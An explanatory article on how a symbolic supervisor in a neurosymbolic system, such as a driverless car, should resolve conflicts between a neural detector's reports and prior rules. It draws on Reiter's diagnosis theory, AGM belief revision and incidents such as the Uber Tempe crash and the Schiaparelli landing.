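# When learned perception contradicts prior knowledge: how a symbolic supervisor should decide

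## The supervisor, the perceiver and the two ways to be wrong

Some AI systems combine a *learned perceiver* with a *symbolic supervisor*. The perceiver, usually a neural network, turns raw sensor data into statements about the world, such as "there is a pedestrian ahead" from a camera image. It learns what a pedestrian looks like from a large collection of examples rather than a written description. The supervisor holds rules and facts in an explicit form that people can read and edit. It compares the perceiver's statements with these rules and facts, then decides what the whole system believes (which statements it keeps to reason from) and does. Such designs belong to a wider family called neurosymbolic AI.

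A *report* is a statement that the perceiver issues. It is certain that the perceiver issued it, but not that it is true. *Prior knowledge* is the stock of rules and facts that the supervisor holds before the report arrives. Most of the time the two agree and the supervisor has little to do. The hard case is a report that cannot be true under the supervisor's rules. The perceiver may have made a mistake, or the rules may be wrong, or they may be right in general but wrong in this case. The contradiction alone doesn't show which has happened, and the system still has to do something.

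### Why systems combine the two

The symbolic supervisor and the learned perceiver each make up for weaknesses in the other. Sinha, Premsri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks*, trace the decline of purely rule-based AI to the work of defining every concept and rule by hand for each task, and to its difficulty with messy real-world data. Deep learning eased those problems, but networks need a great deal of data, their workings are hard to explain, and they can fail in situations unlike any in their training. In the usual combination, the network supplies probabilities for symbolic concepts such as "pedestrian", and the symbolic part reasons with them. A rule needs no training examples, which helps most with events so rare that the training data may contain none.

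In *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, Mättas, Järv and Tammet sort the many ways of joining a neural network and a symbolic component by the interface between them. A supervisor follows one of their patterns, in which the symbolic component checks the network's outputs and then accepts, rejects or repairs them.

Companies that build driverless cars use related arrangements. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs onboard software at the driverless-taxi company Waymo, says not to rely on a better model alone because even the best ones "still hallucinate". Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate validation layer that checks every path the company's driving model proposes against physical limits and traffic law. The chipmaker NVIDIA pairs a safety-certified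 perception and planning system with an end-to-end one, in which learned models handle every step from sensor data to driving.

These are similar to a symbolic supervisor but not the same. Waymo's layer is AI-based and checks what the car is about to do, whereas the supervisor discussed here also checks what the detector has reported. Checks on plans are common in automated driving. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of the field, describes monitors that test a planned path against formal rules such as a speed limit. When a monitor finds a violation, the system rejects the plan or a safety supervisor steps in.

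But checking plans doesn't correct earlier errors in perception. If the car fails to detect a pedestrian, a path straight through that pedestrian will pass the check. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about shields, which are filters that block forbidden actions while a system runs. Their guarantees hold only under assumptions about perception. The system therefore also needs a way to decide which perception reports to accept.

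### A pedestrian on the motorway

Suppose a driverless car's map places it on a motorway. Its supervisor holds the rule "there are no pedestrians on motorways". Its detector reports a pedestrian ahead. The example is invented, and so are its numbers:

- A pedestrian is present in 1 of 100,000 situations, where a situation is a few seconds of motorway driving.
- When a pedestrian is present, the detector reports one 95% of the time.
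- When no pedestrian is present, the detector still reports one in 1 of 1,000 situations.

The supervisor's rule, "no pedestrians on motorways", has a real counterpart in Rule 253 of the Highway Code's *Motorways (253 to 274)*, which lists pedestrians first among those who must not use British motorways. Rule 253 is a prohibition that binds pedestrians, but the supervisor uses its version to predict that none will be on the road, and that prediction can be false. A rule about the car's own conduct, such as a speed limit, is different because nothing the detector reports could show it to be untrue.

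The rule that there are no pedestrians on motorways is a very good prediction but not a perfect one, because drivers break down and get out. *Reproducing Reported road casualties in Great Britain* (rOpenSci), which recalculates official statistics, reports that 4% of pedestrian deaths between 2020 and 2024 happened on motorways, a figure that includes people standing outside their vehicles. On a Californian interstate, a Tesla that was reportedly driving itself struck and killed a 71-year-old pedestrian (Barmann, 2026, *Elderly Man Killed By Tesla In Self-Driving Mode on I-80 In Vallejo*). Road works also routinely put people on foot beside fast traffic, and driverless cars have handled them badly. Waymo stopped all its freeway rides in November 2026 after California's regulator restricted them over repeated incursions into construction zones (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways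 After A Series Of Incidents*).

The supervisor's rule is therefore slightly false as written, but it is still worth having. A program that always predicted "no pedestrian" would be right 99,999 times in 100,000.

### What makes it a conflict

In logic, a set of statements is *consistent* if they could all be true together. A set *entails* another statement if that statement is true in every possible case where the whole set is true. "The car is on a motorway" and "there are no pedestrians on motorways" together entail that there is no pedestrian on the road ahead, but the perceiver reports one. A *conflict* is a case like this, where a report and the prior knowledge are inconsistent.

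Any two of the three statements are consistent, but all three together are not, so at least one is false. If the car is on a motorway and a pedestrian is ahead, the rule has an exception. If the rule holds and a pedestrian is ahead, the map is wrong and the car is on some other road. If the map and the rule are both right, the detector has made a mistake. Logic alone cannot determine which statement is false.

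The supervisor can always record that the detector has reported a pedestrian without contradicting its belief that the motorway is empty, because detectors make mistakes. The contradiction arises only when the supervisor concludes from the report that there is a pedestrian.

*Consistency-based Abductive Reasoning over Perceptual Errors of Multiple Pre-trained Models* (Leiva, Ngu and colleagues, 2025) builds that step into a logic program for recognising objects in simulated aerial images. The program takes each neural model's predictions as observations. A separate statement records whether the system accepts that model's predictions for a given class of object. A prediction becomes a belief about the object only if the system accepts it and no error rule has flagged it. Here, two beliefs conflict when they put one object into two incompatible classes. The designer can allow a small amount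 of conflict.

All this assumes that "pedestrian" means the same thing in both parts, which may not be true. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) gives the example of a car trained under the rule that it must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. Because both call for the same action, the network can confuse them and still stop every time it should. Marra and colleagues point out that the confusion becomes dangerous when someone reuses the network in an emergency vehicle, which may cross red lights but must still stop for people. A milder mismatch could arise on the motorway if the rule's author was thinking of people out for a walk, but the detector responds to anyone on foot, including a driver beside a broken-down van. In the running example, "pedestrian" means any person on foot on the road in both parts.

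Consistency is a yes-or-no matter, so weighing a rare event against a rare mistake requires probability. The *conditional probability* of A given B, written P(A | B), is the share of cases with B in which A also holds. The detector's 95% is P(report | pedestrian), but the supervisor needs P(pedestrian | report), which is far smaller with these figures. The *odds* of something are the probability that it is so divided by the probability that it is not. A probability of 1 in 100,000 is odds of 1 to 99,999, and 95% is odds of 19 to 1.

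### Four outcomes and two bad policies

Once the detector has reported a pedestrian, there either is one or there isn't, and the supervisor either accepts the report or rejects it.

| | Supervisor accepts the report | Supervisor rejects the report |
|---|---|---|
| **A pedestrian is there** | True anomaly accepted: the car responds to a real person | True anomaly suppressed: the car disregards a real person |
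| **No pedestrian is there** | False report accepted: the car responds to nothing, perhaps by braking hard in fast traffic | False report rejected: the car drives on, correctly |

A *true anomaly* is a real event that, according to prior knowledge, should not happen. A *false report* is a report of something that is not there. *Suppression* is rejecting a report of a true anomaly because it contradicts prior knowledge. The table leaves out the 5% of pedestrians whom the detector misses. They produce no report that could conflict with prior knowledge, so no policy for handling reports can help them.

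Always trusting one source eliminates one kind of error but maximizes the other. The simplest policy is to always trust the sensor. The supervisor then never suppresses a report, but it accepts every false one, which is one for every 1,000 situations with an empty road, and it makes no use of its prior knowledge. The opposite policy is to always trust the rule. The car then never responds to a phantom, but it also ignores every pedestrian the detector finds. The detector reports 95 of every 100 people on the motorway, and the supervisor rejects all 95 reports.

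Shakarian, Simari and Bastian (2025), in *Probabilistic Foundations for Metacognition via Hybrid-AI*, give this trade-off a general form. They study rules that mark a perceiver's output as an error whenever some condition holds, and they measure the effect with two standard quantities. *Precision* is the share of accepted reports that are true. *Recall* is the share of real cases that end in an accepted report. Rejecting reports can only lower recall, and they prove by how much:

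loss of recall = P(true | report, condition) × P(condition | report) × recall ÷ precision

If we consider only motorway driving and the condition is "the car is on a motorway", the condition holds for every report, so the second factor is 1. The first factor is then the detector's precision, which cancels against the precision at the end, leaving only the recall. The loss is therefore the full 95 percentage points, however accurate the detector's reports are. Precision after the loss is undefined, because no accepted reports remain.

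Shakarian and colleagues also show that such a rule raises precision exactly when reports made under the condition are wrong more often than the perceiver's reports in general. Pedestrians are common in towns and very rare on motorways, so reports of pedestrians on motorways are wrong far more often than the average report, and rejecting them all raises overall precision. Overall recall hardly changes, because so few pedestrians are on motorways. Someone who tested the car on all roads together would therefore see higher precision and almost the same recall, even though the car would ignore every pedestrian on a motorway.

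Neither policy depends on the particular report. To reduce both kinds of error at once, a supervisor needs evidence that tends to differ between true and false reports, such as a reading from a second sensor or another look a moment later. Leiva and colleagues observe that filtering out errors often lowers recall, and they use several neural models to try to recover some of it. A supervisor can also weigh prior knowledge without treating it as decisive. Waymo describes its detailed maps as a "prior" and treats them as one more input alongside the sensors. Marra and colleagues ask more generally which knowledge to encode, how strongly to enforce it, and under what assumptions, since wrong or overly strict constraints can make a system worse.

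### Three decisions

A conflict requires the supervisor to make three decisions, rather than a single choice to accept or reject. A good answer to one of the three can be a bad answer to another.

One question is what the supervisor should believe, such as whether to add "there is a pedestrian ahead" to the statements it reasons from, or what probability to give it. The answer depends only on the evidence, not on how terrible it would be to hit someone.

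Deciding what to do is separate from deciding what to believe, and it depends on the stakes. The supervisor can slow the car for a pedestrian who is probably not there, or keep driving when it believes a pedestrian is present but safely behind a barrier. It can also leave its belief open until more evidence comes in, but at motorway speed the car keeps moving while the supervisor puts off choosing an action.

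Afterwards, someone must decide what to change. The map may need correcting, the rule may need an exception, the detector may need more training, or nothing may need to change because the mistake was an ordinary, expected one. This work can take weeks and draw on many incidents. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a process in which an automated critic flags poor driving in the company's records, the company generates better alternatives as training data, and the revised software returns to the road only after simulation and a safety review. That process mainly repairs the learned side. The symbolic side also needs repair, and the framework in *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) lets people update the shared rules and facts at any point in a system's life.

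Systems go wrong when a single decision settles all three. If the car can brake only for pedestrians it has accepted as real, its designers have to make it accept weak evidence to keep it safe, and its model of the road fills with people who are not there. If accepting a report means rewriting the rule, one false detection can delete a rule that is right 99,999 times in 100,000. If rejecting a report means erasing it, no record remains of the real pedestrians whose reports were rejected but who came to no harm, and the engineers cannot find out that the rule was wrong.

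## Finding which assumption is at fault

When statements conflict, logic can produce an exact list of those that might be false and shorten it as more evidence comes in, but it cannot pick out the false one. The quality of the list depends on what the designer wrote into the system beforehand and on how the system first turns the detector's output into a statement.

### From scores to statements

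For each object it finds, a neural detector typically produces a score between 0 and 1 for each possible label, such as "pedestrian" or "vehicle". The system reports a label only if its score passes a threshold, and the supervisor reasons with the reported labels.

Suppose an object ahead scores 0.48 for "pedestrian". The system reports nothing if the threshold is 0.5, but at 0.45 the same image produces a report, and the supervisor has a conflict to resolve. Lowering the threshold creates more conflicts, many of them from shadows and signs, while raising it makes the detector miss more real people. The detector's figures of 95% and 1 in 1,000 in the running example are for one particular threshold, and changing it changes both.

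Labels can also hide a conflict. A person pushing a bicycle might score 0.40 for "pedestrian", 0.35 for "cyclist" and 0.25 for "unknown object". If the system only reports labels that score above 0.5, it reports no one, even though the two labels that imply a person add up to 0.75. The designer can avoid this by adding a broader label, "person", or by passing all the scores to the supervisor.

A self-driving Uber test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, after failing to settle on a label for her. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the timeline. The car's sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The system labelled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a vehicle again, and then switched between those two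 labels several times in about a second. It changed the label to "bicycle" 2.6 seconds before the impact, to "unknown object" at 1.5 seconds and back to "bicycle" at 1.2 seconds, and never labelled her a pedestrian.

The system used an object's label and past positions to predict where the object would go. Whenever the label changed, the system discarded the past positions. It therefore kept treating a woman walking steadily across the road as a new object with no history. It assumed that each new object was standing still and then, if the label lasted, that it was travelling along the next lane. The system recognised that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had built in a one-second delay before emergency braking because it was worried about false alarms, and the car struck the woman at 39 miles per hour.

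The NTSB found that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to watch the road while she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes.

A supervisor that received only the top-ranked labels would have had no report of a pedestrian that night, and so no conflict to resolve. But the sensor data was good evidence for a vaguer claim, that something was moving across the road.

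### Listing the suspects

Once there is a report, the supervisor can look for what might be wrong. The standard method comes from *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (Reiter, 1987), whose main examples are faulty electronic circuits. It attaches an explicit assumption, "this is working normally", to each thing that could fail. For example, the designer states that a gate in a circuit gives a certain output *if it is not abnormal*, so the description implies nothing about what a broken gate does.

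The method needs three ingredients: a description of the system (SD), a finite list of components, and a set of observations (OBS). Writing AB(c) for "component c is abnormal", a group of components C is a *conflict set* if

SD ∪ OBS ∪ {not AB(c), for every c in C} is inconsistent.

Given the observations, the members of a conflict set cannot all be working normally. A *diagnosis* is a minimal group of components such that, if the supervisor treats them as abnormal and all the others as normal, the description and the observations can both be true. "Minimal" means that every member is needed. A group of two can be minimal even when some other component is a diagnosis by itself.

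Every conflict set contains at least one failure, so a diagnosis must include at least one member of each. Such a group is called a *hitting set*. Reiter proved that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the conflict sets.

One of Reiter's examples is a circuit of five gates that adds three binary digits. Given 1, 0 and 1, it should output a sum digit of 0 and a carry digit of 1, but it gets both wrong. The wrong sum gives a conflict set of two gates, and the wrong carry gives one of three. One gate belongs to both sets because it feeds both outputs, so its failure alone could explain both errors. The other two diagnoses each require two faulty gates.

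### The motorway as a diagnosis problem

The supervisor's knowledge about the motorway takes the same form:

- If the detector is working normally, then what it reports is there.
- If the map is working normally, then the car is on a motorway.
- If the rule is holding normally, then there are no pedestrians on motorways.

The observation is that the detector has reported a pedestrian. "Normally" means only "correctly on this occasion", so a detector that gives a false report once in 1,000 situations counts as abnormal on that occasion, though nothing in it is broken.

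The detector's report conflicts with the map and the rule together, so {detector, map, rule} is a conflict set. Dropping any one of the three assumptions restores consistency, so the diagnoses are {detector}, {map} and {rule}.

Friedman and Halpern, in *Belief Revision*, likewise treat an unreliable sensor's reading as the observation, rather than the state of the world it measures. If the designer instead entered "there is a pedestrian" as the observation, the conflict set would contain only {map, rule} and not the detector. The supervisor could then explain a false report only as an error in the map or the rule.

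Suppose a second sensor on the car, a camera with its own detection software, also reports a pedestrian. This adds the conflict set {second sensor, map, rule}. The map and the rule belong to both conflict sets, so each is still a diagnosis by itself. The detector belongs to only one, so blaming it alone leaves the second sensor's report unexplained. The minimal diagnoses are now {map}, {rule} and {detector, second sensor}.

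Reiter gives an algorithm that finds these sets through repeated consistency checks. It starts with any conflict set, here {detector, map, rule}, and excuses one member at a time, meaning it stops assuming that member is normal. Excusing either the map or the rule leaves everything else consistent, so {map} and {rule} are each a diagnosis. If the algorithm excuses the detector, the second sensor still contradicts the map and the rule, so it also excuses a member of that conflict set, which yields {detector, second sensor}. It skips {detector, map} and {detector, rule} because each only adds to a diagnosis it has already found. The algorithm tries single faults before pairs, so a system with little time can stop early and still have all the single-fault diagnoses.

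The list changes in a predictable way as evidence is added. The table assumes that a normal second sensor reports a pedestrian if and only if there is one, and that a normal sign reading correctly identifies the type of road the car is on.

| Evidence | Minimal diagnoses |
|---|---|
| The detector reports a pedestrian | {detector}, {map}, {rule} |
| The second sensor reports one too | {map}, {rule}, {detector, second sensor} |
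| The second sensor reports nobody | {detector}, {map, second sensor}, {rule, second sensor} |
| Both sensors report one, and the car reads a motorway sign | {rule}, {map, sign reading}, {detector, second sensor} |

Reiter proved that if every existing diagnosis predicts the outcome of a measurement, the ones that predicted correctly survive and the rest fail. But a failed diagnosis can return as part of a larger one. The diagnosis {detector} implied that the second sensor would find nobody. When that sensor reported someone, {detector} failed and was replaced by {detector, second sensor}. Agreement between sensors therefore can never logically rule out that they are all wrong, and only increases the number of things that must have gone wrong together.

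The last row of the table is the most useful for avoiding suppression. The supervisor began with three equally suspect assumptions. After two easy checks, an exception to the rule was the only explanation that needed just one fault.

### When one fault is likelier than two

Reiter prefers single-fault diagnoses because we normally expect components to fail independently, so a fault in one doesn't make a fault in another more likely. The probability of two independent faults is the product of their separate probabilities, which is tiny if each fault is rare.

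If the second sensor has the same error rates as the detector and its mistakes are independent of the detector's, both will report a pedestrian on an empty road in 1 of 1,000,000 situations (1/1,000 × 1/1,000). A pedestrian is there in 1 of 100,000 situations. After allowing for pedestrians that either sensor misses, two matching reports are about nine times as likely to come from a real pedestrian as from two simultaneous mistakes.

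But suppose that one in ten of the detector's false reports comes from a life-size picture of a person on the back of a lorry, and that such pictures always cause a false report from the second sensor too. Both sensors then give a false report in at least 1 of 10,000 situations, which is ten times as often as a pedestrian is present. The double fault is now the more likely explanation, even though the conflict sets haven't changed. Preferring the explanation with fewer faults therefore relies on the assumption that the faults are independent.

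Even when the assumption is sound, counting faults doesn't show which single fault is most likely, so choosing between single-fault diagnoses requires probabilities. With one detector there are three such diagnoses, but in the running example false reports are far more common than real pedestrians.

A designer can represent some shared causes directly. If both cameras look through the same windscreen, the designer can add the windscreen to the list of components. It then belongs to both conflict sets, and {windscreen} becomes a single-fault diagnosis. But the designer has to think of this in advance, because the theory requires a fixed list of the components that might fail, as Reiter acknowledges. The theory cannot handle a *bridge fault*, an accidental connection between two parts of a circuit, because no list of parts includes such a connection.

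Knowing how components usually fail can also help identify the faulty assumption. In *Diagnosis with Behavioral Modes*, De Kleer and Williams describe a component's possible behaviors, both correct and faulty, and give each a probability. For example, a detector might often mistake a road sign for a person in a single frame, but very rarely report a person walking steadily across three lanes when nobody is there. A report of someone walking across the lanes would then be weaker evidence that the detector is wrong and stronger evidence that the map or the rule is.

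NASA tested this kind of diagnosis in space in May 1999, when a program called Remote Agent took control of the Deep Space 1 spacecraft. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) describes how monitoring software turned streams of sensor data into abstract properties, much as a threshold turns scores into labels. A diagnosis program named Livingstone then used a model of the spacecraft to infer its state.

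The engineers simulated several failures that looked real to the program, including a failed sensor. JPL, the NASA laboratory that helped run the test, reports in *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) that the software correctly identified the fault as being in the sensor and not in the device it was measuring. Marc Rayman, the mission's chief engineer, compared the problem to a car's warning light, which can mean that either the engine or the light is faulty. A program that treated every sensor reading as correct would have diagnosed a working device as broken.

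The engineers had planned those failures, so the experiment is weaker evidence about faults that nobody expected. One such fault occurred during the same day's run, when some supporting software failed to confirm that the ion engine had changed state. Nayak and colleagues report that this was outside the experiment's scope and left Remote Agent with a picture of the spacecraft that no longer matched its actual state, though the mismatch was harmless.

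### Sorting the prior knowledge

Reiter's method leaves the designer to decide which statements get a "working normally" assumption. If a statement has no such assumption, the method can never find it at fault. When a report contradicts only statements of this kind, the method can fault only the sensor, even if many other sensors agree with it. So the designer has to consider, for each piece of prior knowledge, what a contradicting report would mean.

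| Kind of knowledge | Example | What a contradicting report would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | A pedestrian is a person on foot | A label is wrong, or two parts of the system use a word differently |
| Physical limit | Nobody can run at 100 km/h | A measurement or calculation is wrong, though not necessarily the newest one |
| Statistical regularity | There are almost never pedestrians on motorways | Either a mistake or one of the rare exceptions |
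| Norm | Pedestrians must not use motorways | If the report is true, someone is breaking the rule, which remains in force |
| Fact that may be out of date | This road is a motorway | The record may have been wrong from the start, or the world may have changed |

Definitions and true physical limits can safely go without the assumption. Friedman and Halpern similarly distinguish what an agent knows, which is true and cannot be contradicted by a correct observation, from what it merely believes. The other kinds in the table are beliefs in this sense. The supervisor may hold some much more firmly than others, an ordering logicians call entrenchment, but it must be able to give up any of them.

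#### Physical limits

A violated physical limit is strong evidence of an error somewhere, but the error may be in something the system accepted long before. In October 2016 the European Space Agency (ESA) lost Schiaparelli, a test lander, during its descent to Mars. *ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), the agency's official account of the inquiry, gives the sequence of events.

When the parachute opened, the lander began to rotate faster than its rotation sensor could measure, and the sensor signalled that it had reached its limit. While the signal lasted, the software assumed that the lander was turning steadily at the maximum measurable rate, when it was actually swinging back and forth. By the time the signal stopped, the software's estimate of the lander's orientation was wrong by about 165 degrees, which implied that the lander was almost upside down.

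The radar later gave coherent distances to the ground. The software converted each distance to an altitude by multiplying it by the cosine of the lander's estimated angle from the vertical. That estimate was between 90 and 180 degrees, where the cosine is negative, so the calculated altitude was below ground level.

The software did not check whether an altitude was plausible. It did compare the radar with the rotation sensor, and that check failed for more than five seconds. The system then used the radar anyway, on the assumption that landing was impossible without it, and never checked whether its orientation estimate was wrong. It released the parachute and fired the thrusters for three seconds. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* gives the planned duration as 30 seconds. The lander then fell freely from about 3.7 kilometres and hit the ground at roughly 150 metres per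 second.

Reiter's method would have identified the faulty assumption. A lander that is still falling cannot be below the ground, so {radar, orientation estimate} is a conflict set. It also cannot hang upside down from its parachute, so {orientation estimate} is a conflict set by itself and the only minimal diagnosis. The newest reading, from the radar, was correct, and the error was in an estimate the software had relied on since the parachute opened.

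The designers had considered only faults in the radar and treated the orientation estimate as free of error, according to a summary of the inquiry in Spaceflight101's *Weak Simulations, Inadequate Software & Mismanagement caused Schiaparelli Crash Landing*. The BBC's *Schiaparelli* reports the inquiry's view that the craft could still have landed safely if other checks had been in place.

The same summary shows the risk of mistaking a simulation result for a physical limit. The designers did not properly provide for rotation beyond the sensor's range because their parachute simulations had never come close to it. The model behind those simulations was inadequate, and the real lander exceeded the range. A designer who writes "this cannot happen" should be able to point to a law of physics. If the reason is that it has never happened in a simulation, the statement is a statistical regularity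 and needs an assumption that can fail.

#### Norms

The rule "pedestrians are forbidden here" is evidence for "no pedestrian is here" only to the extent that people obey it. A ban on crossing a busy shopping street and a ban on walking along a motorway may be equally strict in law, but people may ignore the first every few minutes and almost never break the second. The supervisor therefore needs to know how often people comply, which it can't learn from the text of the law.

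The Tempe crash shows how a norm can shape a system's predictions. The NTSB found that the woman broke Arizona law by crossing away from a crosswalk, and that the system's design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software did not assign a pedestrian a goal, such as crossing the road, unless they were near a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing from the person's movement, but only if it kept labelling them a pedestrian, which it never did in her case.

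Uber's software was much better prepared to predict the movements of people who obeyed the law than of people who didn't, but it had no flat rule that nobody crosses between crosswalks. Because the expectation wasn't written down explicitly, a supervisor checking for contradictions would have found none. To make such a conflict visible, the designer has to state the expectation, for example as "people usually cross at crosswalks", and include an assumption that can fail.

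### Was the belief wrong, or has the world changed?

Suppose the evidence points to the map, and the car is not on a motorway. The car may be on a service road beside the motorway, with the system matching its position to the wrong road. In that case, the belief that it is on a motorway has been false since the car turned off. Or the road may have been a motorway when the surveyors mapped it, and the belief became false when the authorities later turned it into an ordinary road with a pavement.

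Logicians call the change of belief *revision* in the first situation and *update* in the second. In revision, the old beliefs and the new information describe the same state of the world, so if they conflict, at least one of them was wrong. In update, the old beliefs describe an earlier state and may have been right about it.

The same information can lead to different conclusions depending on whether the situation may have changed since it arrived. Suppose a police message places one person on the motorway, either before a bridge or beyond it, and the car then finds the stretch before the bridge empty. If the person has not moved since the message, they must be beyond the bridge. But if they might have been before the bridge and since left the road, the supervisor cannot conclude that anyone is beyond it. In both cases, the car's observation is true and consistent with the message. A supervisor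 that ignored the passage of time would wrongly become certain of where the person is.

The difference also determines which past rejections need review. If the car has been on the service road for ten minutes, the supervisor was using the wrong rule all that time. Any pedestrian reports it rejected because of that rule need review, and many of them were probably true. If the road changed its status last month, rejections from before the change may have been reasonable, and only later ones need review.

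A supervisor can tell a fact that has changed from one that was always wrong only if it records when someone last confirmed each fact that can change. Otherwise, it may treat a road that changed last month as a surveying error and throw out years of sound conclusions. It should also record which facts it used to reject each report, so that when it corrects the map, it can reinstate the true reports it rejected.

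## Revising beliefs when the report is accepted

Suppose the supervisor accepts the report and now believes there is a pedestrian ahead. It also believes that the car is on a motorway and that there are no pedestrians on motorways, and it cannot keep all three beliefs. The standard theory of how to revise beliefs in such cases is AGM, named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, who presented it in *On the logic of theory change* (1985). Two of the three had earlier studied how legal codes change, where a similar problem arises because a provision that a legislature wants to repeal may still follow from the others.

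### Adding, removing and revising

AGM represents the supervisor's beliefs as a *belief set*, which contains the statements the supervisor accepts and everything that follows from them. No real program works out all the consequences of its beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) describes the belief set as what a believer is committed to, rather than what it has worked out.

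Writing K for the belief set and p for a statement, AGM has three operations:

- *Expansion*, K + p, adds p and whatever follows, and removes nothing.
- *Contraction*, K ÷ p, removes p, along with enough other beliefs that p no longer follows from the rest.
- *Revision*, K ∗ p, adds p and removes whatever it must to keep the beliefs consistent.

Expansion is enough when a report contradicts none of the supervisor's existing beliefs. In the motorway case it would be useless, because in classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction. If the supervisor added the pedestrian without removing anything, its beliefs would imply "the road is clear", "the road is blocked" and every other statement.

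Revision avoids this by combining the other two operations. The *Levi identity*, named after the philosopher Isaac Levi, defines it as

K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

where ¬p means "not p". The supervisor first retracts "there is no pedestrian ahead" and then adds "there is a pedestrian ahead". The retraction is the hard part. "There is no pedestrian ahead" follows from the map and the rule together, so if the supervisor deleted only that sentence, it would immediately follow again. The supervisor has to give up the map or the rule as well.

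AGM sets conditions, called postulates, that any reasonable revision should meet, but it doesn't prescribe one way of revising. In the table, Cn(X) means everything that follows from X, ∈ means "belongs to", ⊆ means "is contained in", and ∧ means "and".

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K ∗ p = Cn(K ∗ p) | The result includes everything that follows from it |
| Success | p ∈ K ∗ p | The supervisor believes the new statement |
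| Inclusion | K ∗ p ⊆ K + p | The result has nothing beyond what the old beliefs and p together imply |
| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K ∗ p = K + p | If p contradicts nothing, the supervisor just adds it |
| Consistency | If p is consistent, so is K ∗ p | The result has no contradiction unless p is one |
| Extensionality | If p and q are equivalent, K ∗ p = K ∗ q | The wording of the statement makes no difference |
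| Superexpansion | K ∗ (p ∧ q) ⊆ (K ∗ p) + q | Accepting p and q together gives nothing beyond accepting p and then adding q |
| Subexpansion | If ¬q ∉ K ∗ p, then (K ∗ p) + q ⊆ K ∗ (p ∧ q) | If q fits with the result of accepting p, accepting both together gives everything that adding q would |

### Choosing between the map and the rule

To choose what to give up, the supervisor uses *entrenchment*, the ordering of its beliefs by how unwilling it is to give them up.

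The same information can take the form of an ordering of possible worlds, which is easier to work with. A *possible world* is a complete description of how things might be. Each world gets a *rank*, which is a whole number measuring how surprising it would be, or infinity if it is ruled out. Rank 0 means unsurprising. The supervisor believes whatever is true in all the worlds of rank 0. To revise by p, it switches to believing whatever is true in all the lowest-ranked worlds where p is true. The logician Adam Grove proved that this procedure produces the same revisions as entrenchment.

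The motorway example has two open questions, whether the road is a motorway and whether a pedestrian is ahead, so it needs only four worlds. The rule, applied to this stretch of road at this moment, is false only in the world where the road is a motorway and a pedestrian is ahead. The table gives three possible rankings, with invented numbers.

| Possible world | Reliable map | Doubtful map | Doubtful map, quiet side road |
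|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway, no pedestrian | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Motorway, pedestrian | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Other road, no pedestrian | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Other road, pedestrian | 3 | 2 | 3 |

Under all three rankings, the supervisor starts with the same beliefs: the car is on a motorway and nobody is ahead. When it accepts the pedestrian, only the two worlds with a pedestrian remain. With the reliable map, the motorway world is less surprising, so the supervisor still believes the car is on a motorway and concludes that the rule has an exception. With the doubtful map, the world with the other road is less surprising, so the supervisor keeps the rule and concludes that the car is not on a motorway.

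The choice matters even though both supervisors accept that there is a pedestrian, because a supervisor can draw false conclusions from a true report. One that places itself on a motorway may look for a broken-down vehicle nearby, while one that places itself on an ordinary road may predict junctions, oncoming traffic and a lower speed limit.

The last column shows why the supervisor can't just compare the two beliefs and delete the weaker one. How entrenched a belief is depends on the least surprising world in which it is false. For the belief that the car is on a motorway, that world is the empty side road, at rank 1. For the rule, it is the motorway with a pedestrian, at rank 2. The rule is more entrenched than the belief about the road, yet the supervisor gives up the rule. Map errors are fairly common here, but a map error and a pedestrian on a quiet side road would be two surprises,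 while a driver getting out of a broken-down car on the motorway is only one.

AGM's formal test gives the same result. When the supervisor retracts p, it keeps another belief q exactly when "p or q" is more entrenched than p. Here p is "there is no pedestrian" and q is "this is a motorway". "p or q" is false only when there is a pedestrian on the side road, which has rank 3. Since p is already false at rank 2, it is less entrenched than "p or q", and the supervisor keeps its belief that this is a motorway.

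The two worlds with a pedestrian could also have equal ranks. The supervisor would then believe that there is a pedestrian and that either the map or the rule is wrong, without choosing between them. This is sensible when it has no evidence about which is wrong.

### What the postulates leave open

All these revisions satisfy all eight postulates. The postulates limit which revisions are acceptable but do not determine a unique one (Aravanis, 2025, *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl*). The ordering has to come from somewhere else. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026), a survey of the field, finds that AGM gives limited guidance on how to get it from users, data or experts.

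Gärdenfors suggested keeping the beliefs with the most explanatory power, so a law of nature would usually outrank a single fact. In the motorway example, this would favour the rule that there are no pedestrians on motorways over the map, and the supervisor would decide that the car had left the motorway whenever it accepted a pedestrian. But the rule is a statistical regularity, not a law of nature, and a map position that the car confirmed a minute ago may be much better supported. A designer would do better to compare how often the map is wrong with how often people walk on motorways.

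The AGM postulates also permit some very bad revisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an operation that discards all the old beliefs whenever a new statement p contradicts them, and keeps only p and its consequences. A supervisor that used it would lose its beliefs about its own car's speed, the positions of the other cars and the rest of the Highway Code when it accepted a contradictory report of one pedestrian. Logicians have proposed extra postulates, compatible with AGM, that protect beliefs unrelated to the new statement.

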